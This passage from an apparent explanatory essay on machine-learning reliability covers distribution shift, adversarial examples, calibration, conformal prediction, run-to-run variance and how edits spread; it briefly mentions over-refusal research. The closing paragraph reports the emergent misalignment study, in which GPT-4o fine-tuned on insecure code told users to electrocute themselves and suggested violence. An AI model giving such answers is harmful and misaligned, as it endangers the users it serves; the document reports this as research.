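| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | cameras in other places | 0.536 |

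The models usually did worse on the new data, but those that did better on the old data also did better on the new. A plot of the models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old data was close to a straight line. More training data, longer training and different settings changed both accuracies but rarely moved a model off that line.

The two findings are compatible. The models in Miller and colleagues' plots range from poor to excellent, so the line predicts large differences between them. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with practically the same ordinary accuracy. A line would predict almost no difference between those networks, and any difference that remained would be scatter around it.

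Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, models learned to detect the spread of breast cancer in images of tissue samples, then were tested on images from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on images from the new one. This variation remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds don't fully explain it.

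Two other papers from 2022 disagreed about how common such exceptions are. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* found that, among measures computed without additional shifted data, error on the old data best predicted error on the new data. It concluded that builders should mainly try to reduce error on the old data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues found real datasets where higher accuracy on the old inputs went with lower accuracy on the new ones. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this because of the models they compared.

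Research since 2025 has made the straight lines less reassuring. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) studied spurious features, which, like the surgical ink, go with a class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They derived conditions under which new data can reveal that a model relies on such features, and showed that old and new accuracy shouldn't have a strong positive correlation under these conditions. Most standard benchmarks do have that correlation, so the lines may partly result from researchers choosing shifts in which spurious features do little harm.

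Averages can also hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the new data of several benchmarks for subsets where models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse. Such a search can find some unlucky examples even in harmless data, so the subsets' size and content matter. Some contained more than half of the new data, and their examples shared recognisable features. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT EECS, describes chest X-ray models whose overall performance improved while they got worse for patients with an enlarged heart or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

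A good result on one kind of new data may not carry over to another kind either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested the language models OLMo2 and OPT on several shifted test sets during fine-tuning. After controlling for performance on the original task, they found that results on two test sets were sometimes positively and sometimes negatively correlated, depending on the model. This conflicts with *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, which recommends using additional shifted test sets as the most reliable way to choose a model.

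For language models, changes of wording seem to be one of the milder shifts. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that models answered rephrased questions more consistently on tasks they were good at, and that the increase was much larger than higher accuracy alone would produce. Its suggestion that robustness may deserve less attention goes too far if it includes changes of content. *TS-Fault* (2026) found the opposite pattern in 21 time-series forecasting models, which are not classifiers. Those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust to faults in the data (rank correlation −0.544), and the third most accurate was the least robust. The measure of robustness may explain part of this, because it uses the increase in error relative to the clean error, and the same increase looks larger for an accurate model.

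Builders can sometimes check without labels whether their models' accuracies on old and new data fall on a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compared how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on old and on new data. Where these agreement rates formed a straight line, the accuracies did too, with nearly the same slope and position, so builders could estimate accuracy on new inputs without labelling them. This pattern is not guaranteed to hold, and the estimate is again an average over all the new inputs.

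### Why errors lie close to correct answers

A classifier can get an input right and a nearly identical one wrong. Researchers call these errors adversarial examples because an adversary might look for them, but they exist even if no one is looking. According to Ford and colleagues, they lie so close to correctly classified inputs in large part because of the geometry of inputs with many coordinates.

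A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. We can make noisy versions of it by adding to each value an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. The whole change typically has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of these noisy images wrong.

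In the simplest case, a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the errors, and only movement at right angles to it matters. The noise in that direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it exceeds 0.23 in 1% of cases. A 1% error rate therefore means that the boundary is 0.23 from the original image, less than a twentieth of the distance to a typical noisy image. Adding dimensions makes the noise longer but doesn't move the boundary. With only three dimensions, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, and the boundary would still be at 0.23.

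The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this result to errors of any shape. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy images that the classifier gets wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The inequality states that

$$\text{median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

with equality if the boundary is flat. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.01$ the right-hand side is 0.23, so at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever classifier produced the 1%. A flat boundary is the best case. Reducing the error rate helps only slowly, since even a rate of one in a million allows a median distance of at most 0.48.

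Small random disturbances still rarely cause errors. A step of length 0.23 in a random direction moves the image only about 0.004 towards the boundary, because nearly all of the step is in the other 3,071 directions. The same classifier can therefore label the image correctly after 99% of random changes of length 5.5, yet mislabel it after one particular change of length 0.23.

The inequality covers noisy images, and the distance from an original image also depends on the shape of the boundary. Ford and colleagues measured both. Nobody can compute the distance to the nearest error exactly for a large network, so they searched for errors and recorded the closest one they found. For most original images, the distance was close to what a flat boundary would imply. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ turned 0.1% of the noisy images into a particular wrong class. The formula predicts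 an error of that class at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. In a CIFAR-10 example with $\sigma = 0.04$ and a noise error rate of 0.21%, the search found an error at 0.159, where the formula gives 0.115. (The paper prints 0.081, which fits a rate of 2.1%.)

Many coordinates vary independently in noisy images, but not in natural photographs. The effect is called concentration of measure, and it means that any set with a noticeable probability lies close to almost all points. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how strongly it applies to real image collections. They searched for a set of images that could be a classifier's errors at a given error rate and that had as few other images as possible nearby. If even that set had many neighbours, any classifier with that error rate would be fragile.

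For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best set found and its neighbours covered 8.3% of images, and a network trained to resist small changes was vulnerable on 10.7%, so concentration could account for most of the network's vulnerability. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 29% and 53%, and the gap between them must have other causes. However, the calculation doesn't show that any training method could find a classifier whose errors fall in the best set.

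Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined the same question at several image resolutions. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which they restate, covers classes spread over a cube with sides of length 1. It says that an image of class $i$ is misclassified or has a differently classified neighbour within distance $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

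$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

provided that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. $U_i$ is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly, $U_i$ is 1, and the bound for $\varepsilon = 1$ is 99.3%. If the class is so concentrated that $U_i$ is 1,000, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

Real classes turned out to be of the second kind. As the resolution increased, they occupied an exponentially shrinking part of the space, which undermines the theorem. But nearby errors became easier to find at higher resolutions, both for ordinary networks and for networks designed to be robust. The number of dimensions clearly matters, but it is not yet known how much of the fragility comes from the geometry of images and how much from the networks.

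### Confidence scores and abstention

Many classifiers report a confidence with each answer, such as a 90% probability that a message is harmful. As with soft labels, good calibration only makes these probabilities right on average over groups of messages. If a classifier gives 1,000 messages a confidence of 90% and 900 of them are harmful, the confidence is right on average. But it might be too high for 500 messages in a dialect, of which 82% are harmful, and too low for the 500 in standard wording, of which 98% are.

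A classifier that is calibrated on old data can also be miscalibrated on new data. For the message filter with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, a score of 0 meant a 1% probability of harm. After the centre of the harmful scores moves from 3 to 2, that probability is 12%, but the filter still reports 1%. *ODP-Bench* (2025) measured much larger calibration errors on two shifted data sets than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the eye disease experiment, two networks had nearly identical calibration on images from the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on images from the new type.

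How well a model's confidence predicts its errors depends on how the inputs change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested how well a language model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct. On one task, the score was 0.93 out of a best possible 1 when the inputs became longer, but only 0.49 when the wording of the prompt changed. The model's accuracy stayed above 90% in both cases, so measuring accuracy would have given little warning that the confidence had become useless. Predictors that used the internal computations behind an answer remained more reliable on most tasks.

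A classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, for instance by sending uncertain messages to a human reviewer. Suppose the message filter, again with equal classes, abstains whenever the score is between 1 and 2. It then sends 13.6% of messages to the reviewer, and its error rate on the rest is 2.6%, compared with 6.7% if it always answers. It would have misclassified only about a third of the messages it sends to the reviewer. The new spellings reduce the benefit of abstaining, because the share of harmful messages that score below 1, and so get through without review, rises from 2.3% to 15.9%.

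Some systems add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting misclassified ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested such detectors on 56 image classifiers. One method, which measures how far an input is from known examples, separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an area under the ROC curve of 88%. When it was used to separate correct from incorrect answers on familiar images, the area was only 63%. Another method scored 50% on that second task, the same as chance. In *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues make the more basic objection that a classifier that has only learned to distinguish known classes can't be expected to recognise inputs that belong to none of them.

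### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any classifier's scores into a set of possible classes, and guarantees that the set contains the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs labelled examples that played no part in training. With 99 of them, the simplest version works like this:

1. For each example, compute how badly its true class fits, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that class.
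2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, put every class into the set whose value is at or below the cut-off.

The proof resembles the argument for the Good–Turing estimate. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, each of the 100 is equally likely to have come last. The value for the new input's true class is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With a probability of at least 90%, it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true class. The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

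This 90% is also an average over inputs. If a tenth of messages are in a dialect, and the sets contain the right class for 18% of those and 98% of the messages in standard wording, the average is 90%.

Prediction sets miss rare classes especially often. One example is the message filter with a base rate of 1% and the correct probabilities for each score. With a guarantee of 99% and many calibration examples, the sets contain the true class for 99.6% of harmless messages but only 35% of harmful ones. For 38% of harmful messages, the set contains only "harmless". For the other 27% it is empty, which the platform could at least treat as a reason for review. The new spellings would reduce the 35% to about 8%, while the average over all messages would fall only from 99% to 98.7%.

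The engineers can get a separate guarantee for each class by calculating its cut-off only from examples of that class. For a 95% guarantee on the harmful class, they need at least 19 harmful examples, which means labelling about 1,900 randomly chosen messages if 1% of messages are harmful. With only 19 examples, the sets will often be too large to be useful. The engineers can do the same for a dialect or any other group they can identify and sample.

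This approach can't be extended to every input. Suppose a 95% guarantee had to hold for one particular message that nobody has sent before, with no assumption about how its class relates to those of other messages. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the examples then can't rule out either class. The set would have to contain "harmful" at least 95% of the time in case the message is harmful, and "harmless" just as often in case it isn't. At least 90% of the time, it would therefore contain both classes, which gives the platform no information about the message.

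## How much the answers vary when training is repeated

If the engineers retrain the message filter on the same examples with a new random seed, its error rate will usually stay about the same, but some of its mistakes will be different. For example, the retrained filter may flag a message that the earlier one let through.

### What is random in training

Training a neural network involves several random choices. The program sets the starting parameters at random and shuffles the examples, often again for every epoch (one pass through the training set). It may also make small random changes to each example, such as mirroring or cropping a photograph (data augmentation). Some methods switch off random parts of the network at each step. The seeds given to the random number generators determine all these choices.

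The hardware adds a source of randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. Because they round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in one test of a single operation. Engineers can switch this variation off, but training then takes roughly 15% longer.

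Researchers have disagreed about which source of variation matters most. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the starting parameters had a larger effect than the order of the examples, and another that found the opposite. Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, training 100 networks for each on CIFAR-10. In each case, two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. Varying all the sources together also gave 10.7%, so the effects were not additive.

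### How a one-bit difference grows

To explain this, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that has the full effect. They trained a network twice with everything identical except one starting parameter, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies were 25.56% and 25.74%. After three epochs they were 30.85% and 41.27%. By the end they were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the answers to individual images had changed. The table shows how often two networks disagreed when the experiment was repeated many times:

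| Task | Error rate | Disagreement, all sources varied | Disagreement, one bit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86% | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% | 20.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, changing one bit of the parameters made the results vary almost as much as changing every source of randomness. Any source of randomness that alters the parameters even slightly can therefore produce nearly the full variation.

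A loss with a single parameter $w$ shows how a tiny difference can grow. Suppose the loss is $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which is lowest at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ and has a peak at 0 between them. With a step size of 0.1, the training rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.1\,(w_t - w_t^3).$$

Near 0 the cubic term is negligible, so each step multiplies $w$ by about 1.1. If one run starts at 0.000001 and another at −0.000001, they move apart until, within about 170 steps, one is close to 1 and the other is close to −1. Both have the same low loss.

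If the loss had only one lowest point, both runs would end there, as happens with linear classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such classifiers, no test answers changed. Adding one hidden layer (a layer of sums between the input and the output) brought the instability back.

The growth is less regular in real networks, which have millions of parameters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, changed a single parameter in one of two identical networks and then trained both with the same data order and augmentation. A change early in training reliably led the networks to different solutions, but the distance between their parameters didn't grow exponentially. The effect fell quickly when the change was made later. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, still found nearly the full variation when they introduced randomness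 only after 50 of 500 epochs, but they left the randomness on until the end instead of making one isolated change.

A replication by Jordan (2023), in an appendix to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows that the effect of a small change also depends on the length of training. Jordan multiplied one random starting parameter by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the small change produced 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement, and different seeds produced about 8.5%.

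### 60,000 runs of the same training

Test accuracy also varies from run to run. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. Many computer vision researchers would regard a gap of that size as a real improvement. Longer training with 500 seeds gave a mean of 90.70% and a standard deviation of 0.20 points. When pretrained networks were fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the best of 50 seeds beat the worst by about half a point. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

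Jordan tested that idea with far more runs. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, 60,000 times for each length. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the best run was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average there.

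Across training runs, a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

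Each image therefore behaves like a biased coin that every run tosses again. If runs misclassify image $i$ with probability $\varepsilon_i$ and the errors are independent, the variance of the error rate on $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149.

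Only the small remainder can come from real differences in quality. Jordan proves that subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance, and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the error rate on the underlying distribution. The estimated standard deviation was 0.033 points. Picard's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for these fully trained networks, whose lucky seeds had an advantage only on a particular test set. It does hold for networks trained for 4 epochs. Some of those runs really were better, since their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on the underlying distribution.

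### Why two runs disagree about as often as each errs

Two runs of a two-class filter that each get 5% of messages wrong can disagree on anywhere from 0% of messages, if they make the same mistakes, to 10%, if they have no mistakes in common. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. When image classifiers differed only in their starting parameters or data order, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

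They derive the equality from a form of calibration that concerns many runs together. Let $q$ be the share of runs that flag a given message. The runs are calibrated if, among all messages with the same $q$, a share $q$ is truly harmful. For example, 30% of the messages that 30% of runs flag would have to be harmful. Now pick a random message from the group with a given $q$:

- A single run is wrong if it flags a harmless message, which has probability $q(1-q)$, or lets a harmful one through, which has probability $(1-q)q$. The total is $2q(1-q)$.
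- Two runs disagree if the first flags the message and the second doesn't, or the other way round. The probability is again $2q(1-q)$.

For $q = 0.3$, both probabilities are 42%. They are equal for every $q$, so their averages over all messages are also equal. The expected disagreement rate therefore equals the expected error rate. The same argument works for more than two classes.

It also gives a simple formula for the variance of the test error with two classes. Across runs, the result on one message is a coin toss with variance $q(1-q)$, which is half the error probability $2q(1-q)$. Averaging over $n$ messages with independent errors gives

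$$\text{variance of the test error} \approx \frac{\text{err}}{2n}.$$

With an error rate of 5% on 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05/20{,}000}$, or 0.16 points. The full theorem adds $(1-1/n)$ times the variance of the error rate on the underlying distribution, which is usually tiny for fully trained networks. Jordan tested the short formula by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in 511 ways. The formula explained 99.6% of the variation between these tasks. With $k > 2$ classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least $\text{err}/(nk)$.

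When a classifier is retrained and tested on the same test set, its error rate varies less than it would if every test example had the same 5% chance of error, as is commonly assumed. This is because many examples are easy or difficult for every run. The assumption gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, which is a reasonable estimate of how much one classifier's error rate would vary between different test sets.

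The equality between error and disagreement depends on calibration, so disagreement alone is not a reliable way to measure the error rate without labels. If every run let every message through, the runs would never disagree, but each would miss all the harmful messages. The same problem can arise when classes overlap. If 30% of a set of identical messages are threats and every run classifies the whole set as harmless, the runs never disagree but each has a 30% error rate.

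Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking the calibration on new data requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as runs disagree more, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Summers and Dinneen's results fit the equality well on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the error rate was 28.1% and the disagreement was 20.7%.

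### Stable averages and unstable answers

Whether this variation matters depends on what the reader is interested in. For average accuracy, it is mostly harmless. If two of Jordan's fully trained networks were tested on the same million new images from the same distribution as the original data, their error counts would typically differ by a few hundred. A company could use either network, and would gain almost nothing by training again in the hope of a better seed.

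The same two networks are quite different for the people who receive their answers, because they would disagree on roughly 50,000 of the million images. If 40% of runs flag a certain harmless message, its sender's treatment depends on the seed. Some errors on such difficult messages are unavoidable, but difficulty alone doesn't justify an arbitrary answer. If the runs are calibrated, 40% of the messages that 40% of runs flag are harmful. A single run misclassifies 48% of these messages, while a majority vote over many runs would let them all through and misclassify only 40%.

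Combining runs makes the answers more consistent and can also make them more accurate. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of two networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.8 points, and two such pairs disagreed on 6.9% of images, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. Groups of 20 networks disagreed on only 2.0%, but required 20 times as much training. Averaging five versions of the network saved during one training run takes less computation, and it reduced disagreement to 6.1%. But voting also makes some errors permanent, because a message that 36% of runs classify correctly will be misclassified every time once enough runs vote on it.

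Two runs may give the same answer but different scores. Banerjee and colleagues therefore compare score distributions as well as accuracy and churn. Suppose a message scores 2.1 in one run and 2.9 in another. Both filters flag it at a threshold of 2, but if engineers later raise the threshold to 2.5, only the second will still flag it.

### When some runs are better than others

Jordan found two kinds of fully trained networks whose quality varied considerably between runs. The first occurred in fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table compares them with the networks trained from scratch:

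| Network and test data | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, sentence pairs | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, sentence pairs | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-Large, nearly all the variation between runs came from real differences in quality, so it is worth repeating the fine-tuning and keeping the best result. Doing this helped little for BERT-Base, where the 15% of runs with the best validation results were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

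The second exception is distribution shift. The accuracy of the 1,000 ImageNet networks had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary images, but 0.179 on ObjectNet's unusual views and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' finding that networks that do equally well on familiar data can differ on altered images. Jordan's method also rules out the small size of the test set as the explanation for the larger variation. Accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar image did little to predict accuracy on the others, except that results on sketches were weakly correlated with those on another collection containing many sketch-like pictures.

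A network's robustness to small input changes can vary far more between training runs than its accuracy does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST with different seeds. For each network and each of 100 test images, they ran a program that tries to prove that no pixel change up to a fixed small size could alter the network's answer. For one such size limit, the program succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points between networks. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.057 points.

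The small number of images can't explain this. If the results for different images were independent, as Jordan's errors nearly were, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points. The networks' results on the two halves of the 100 images were also over 96% correlated, so some networks really were easier to certify than others. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was mostly around 6 points and reached 11.8 at the largest change tested. Values near 6 are only slightly above what independent results could produce, and the correlation between the halves was accordingly lower, falling to 31%.

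The experiment's design limits how far the 28.9-point figure generalises. Le and Cao stopped training when a network reached 99.4% test accuracy, which partly explains why the accuracies were so similar. The program ran for at most five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean the network was fragile. Le and Cao compare the variation with gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. But they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less.

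### Repeated training of language models

Research on language models since 2025 shows a similar contrast between averages and individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely consistent between runs of the same size. The only two exceptions were runs of the largest model, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

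The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps to about 0.5 at the end. If the models chose each of four options equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they gave the same answer to 62.5%.

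Larger models may behave more consistently when training is repeated. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next piece of text. These probabilities first became more similar, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again later in training, while smaller ones never did. Convergence was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, and for words that carry content than for grammatical words such as "the". But size and extra training don't guarantee stability. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, but that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

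There is less evidence for bigger models because repeating their training is expensive. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of training for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, once with each of three different sets of data. The average score over ten tests ranged from 55.5% to 55.7%, while the score on a test of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Because the three models shared the first 90% of their training, complete repeats might differ more.

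An average can also be too unstable to show whether a training method works. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested whether language models learn natural languages more efficiently if they first train on artificial ones, such as sequences of matching brackets. It ran each set-up three times, and the same set-up sometimes produced a gain in one run and a loss in another.

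## Why an edit changes answers it was not aimed at

Retraining the filter with a new random seed changes some of its answers even if the engineers edit nothing. An edit changes more of them, often for messages the engineers never had in mind. An edit would do this even if training involved no randomness, because a classifier can learn about new messages only if its training examples affect its answers to other messages.

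### Why a learner that generalises can't confine an edit

A lookup table stores one answer for each listed input and gives a default answer, such as "harmless", to everything else. Changing the entry for "I will find you a seat near the front" changes the answer to that message and no other. But the table is a poor filter, because it misses any threat that differs from the stored ones by even a comma.

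If a learner uses its training labels to classify new inputs, changing one label must sometimes change the answer to a different input. Suppose no label ever affected the answer to any input but its own. Reversing the training labels one at a time would then never change the answer to a message outside the training set. The learner would give that message the same answer whatever the labels were, so it would have learned nothing about it.

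This doesn't prove that every edit spreads, or show how far an edit will spread. Engineers usually want some spread. If they correct the label of the message about the seat, they hope that "I will find you a table by the window" will also get through, but not "I will find you by the window". The corrected label doesn't specify which similar messages should get through, so the learner has to infer that from the other examples, and its inference can be wrong.

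### A correct example that moves the boundary

A straight line fitted by least squares shows the effect without any randomness, since the same data always give the same line. In an example with four inputs and one feature $x$, the inputs at −2 and −1 have the label −1, and those at 1 and 2 have the label +1. The least-squares line minimizes the sum of squared differences between scores and labels, and here it is $0.6x$. The classifier answers +1 when the score is positive, so its boundary is at 0.

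Now add a correctly labelled example at $x = 6$ with the label +1. The classifier already gets it right, with a score of 3.6. But the new least-squares line is

$$\text{score} = -0.134 + 0.278x,$$

and its boundary is at 0.48. Every input between 0 and 0.48 flips from +1 to −1.

This happens because squared error counts a score of 3.6 as 2.6 too high, even though it is on the correct side. Flattening the line reduces this error but also moves the boundary. If the added example is at $X$ instead of 6, the boundary is at $(6X-10)/(4X+30)$, which reaches 1 when $X$ is 20. If $X$ is greater than 20, adding a correct example makes the classifier misclassify the original example at 1.

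The example at 6 would have little or no effect on other methods. The rule that copies the label of the nearest training example keeps its boundary at 0, halfway between −1 and 1. So does a maximum-margin rule, which places the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples of both classes. Cross-entropy loss would give the new example little weight, because the loss for a correct answer with a score of 3.6 is about 0.03 when the score is converted to a probability with the logistic function.

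These methods aren't always more local, however. If the engineers relabel the example at 1 as −1, the boundary of both the nearest-neighbour and the maximum-margin rule moves from 0 to 1.5. That is slightly further than the least-squares boundary moves, as the first row of the table shows. Each row starts from the least-squares line through all five examples, with its boundary at 0.48, and makes one edit:

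| Edit | Boundary afterwards |
|---|---|
| Label: change the label at 1 to −1 | 1.89 |
| Loss weights: count squared errors on the class +1 twice | −0.31 |
| Feature: cap all values of $x$ at 2 | 0.05 |
| Architecture: fit a parabola instead of a line | −0.30 and 8.17 |

The parabola classifies all five examples correctly, but it bends back down on the right, so it classifies every input above 8.17 as −1. Nothing in the training data suggests that such inputs belong to that class. An engineer who checked only the five examples would see no difference between the line and the parabola.

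### How one training step affects other inputs

In a neural network, edits spread through the parameters that different inputs share. If training takes one small step on an example $x$, the loss on another input $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\, loss(x') \approx -\eta\, \nabla loss(x') \cdot \nabla loss(x).$$

The dot means multiplying the slopes of the two losses parameter by parameter and adding the products. If the sum is positive, the step on $x$ also reduces the loss on $x'$, and if it is negative, the step increases it. A lookup table has a separate parameter for each input, so the sum is zero for any two different inputs. A straight line has only two parameters, which all inputs share, so a step on the example at 6 changes the score at every $x'$ except −1/6, in proportion to $1 + 6x'$.

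In *Stiffness* (2019), Fort, Nowak and colleagues measured such effects in image and text networks. They found that how training on one example affected another depended on their classes and the distance between them. They also defined a critical distance within which an update on one input affects its neighbours. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a more detailed version of the formula to over-refusal, in which a language model refuses harmless prompts.

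The formula approximates the effect of one small step, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and the slopes can change along the way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the similarity between inputs, as measured by the slopes of their scores, stayed relatively stable during training on handwritten digits. If this held in general, engineers might be able to predict from a few gradients which inputs an edit will affect, but experiments on forgetting in language models, described below, show that prediction is harder than that.

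### "Changing anything changes everything"

If the values of one feature change, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper also applies the principle to learning settings, sampling methods, data selection and almost any other adjustment.

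The maxim is too strong if taken literally. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 affects only messages that score between the two, and the example at 6 flipped no answers under the nearest-neighbour rule. Sculley and colleagues based the maxim on experience with real systems and did not measure how often edits spread. Their more lasting contribution was to describe how changes also spread between classifiers.

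One of their cases is a group of classifiers that vote. Suppose three filters each misclassify 10% of messages, independently of one another, and the platform follows the majority. The majority is wrong on 2.8% of messages. Engineers then reduce one filter's error rate to 8%, but a second filter now shares all of its remaining mistakes. The majority is now wrong on 8.2% of messages, nearly three times as many as before, although no filter got worse.

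Classifiers can also form chains, in which one uses another's score as a feature. If the first classifier's scores were always too high, the second will have learned to compensate, so correcting the first makes the second wrong. Sculley and colleagues point out that the engineers who maintain the first classifier may not know about the second, because another team can start using the scores without telling them.

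Some effects appear only after users react, so a test on stored inputs before release can't detect them. A filter may influence its own future training data. If the platform collects new examples from users' reports, and users never see the messages the filter blocks, the next version gets few examples of the threats that the current one catches. Two systems can also affect each other through users. In an example from the paper, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. Improving either changes what users click on, and those clicks change how the other behaves.

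### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on matched control data did not have this effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

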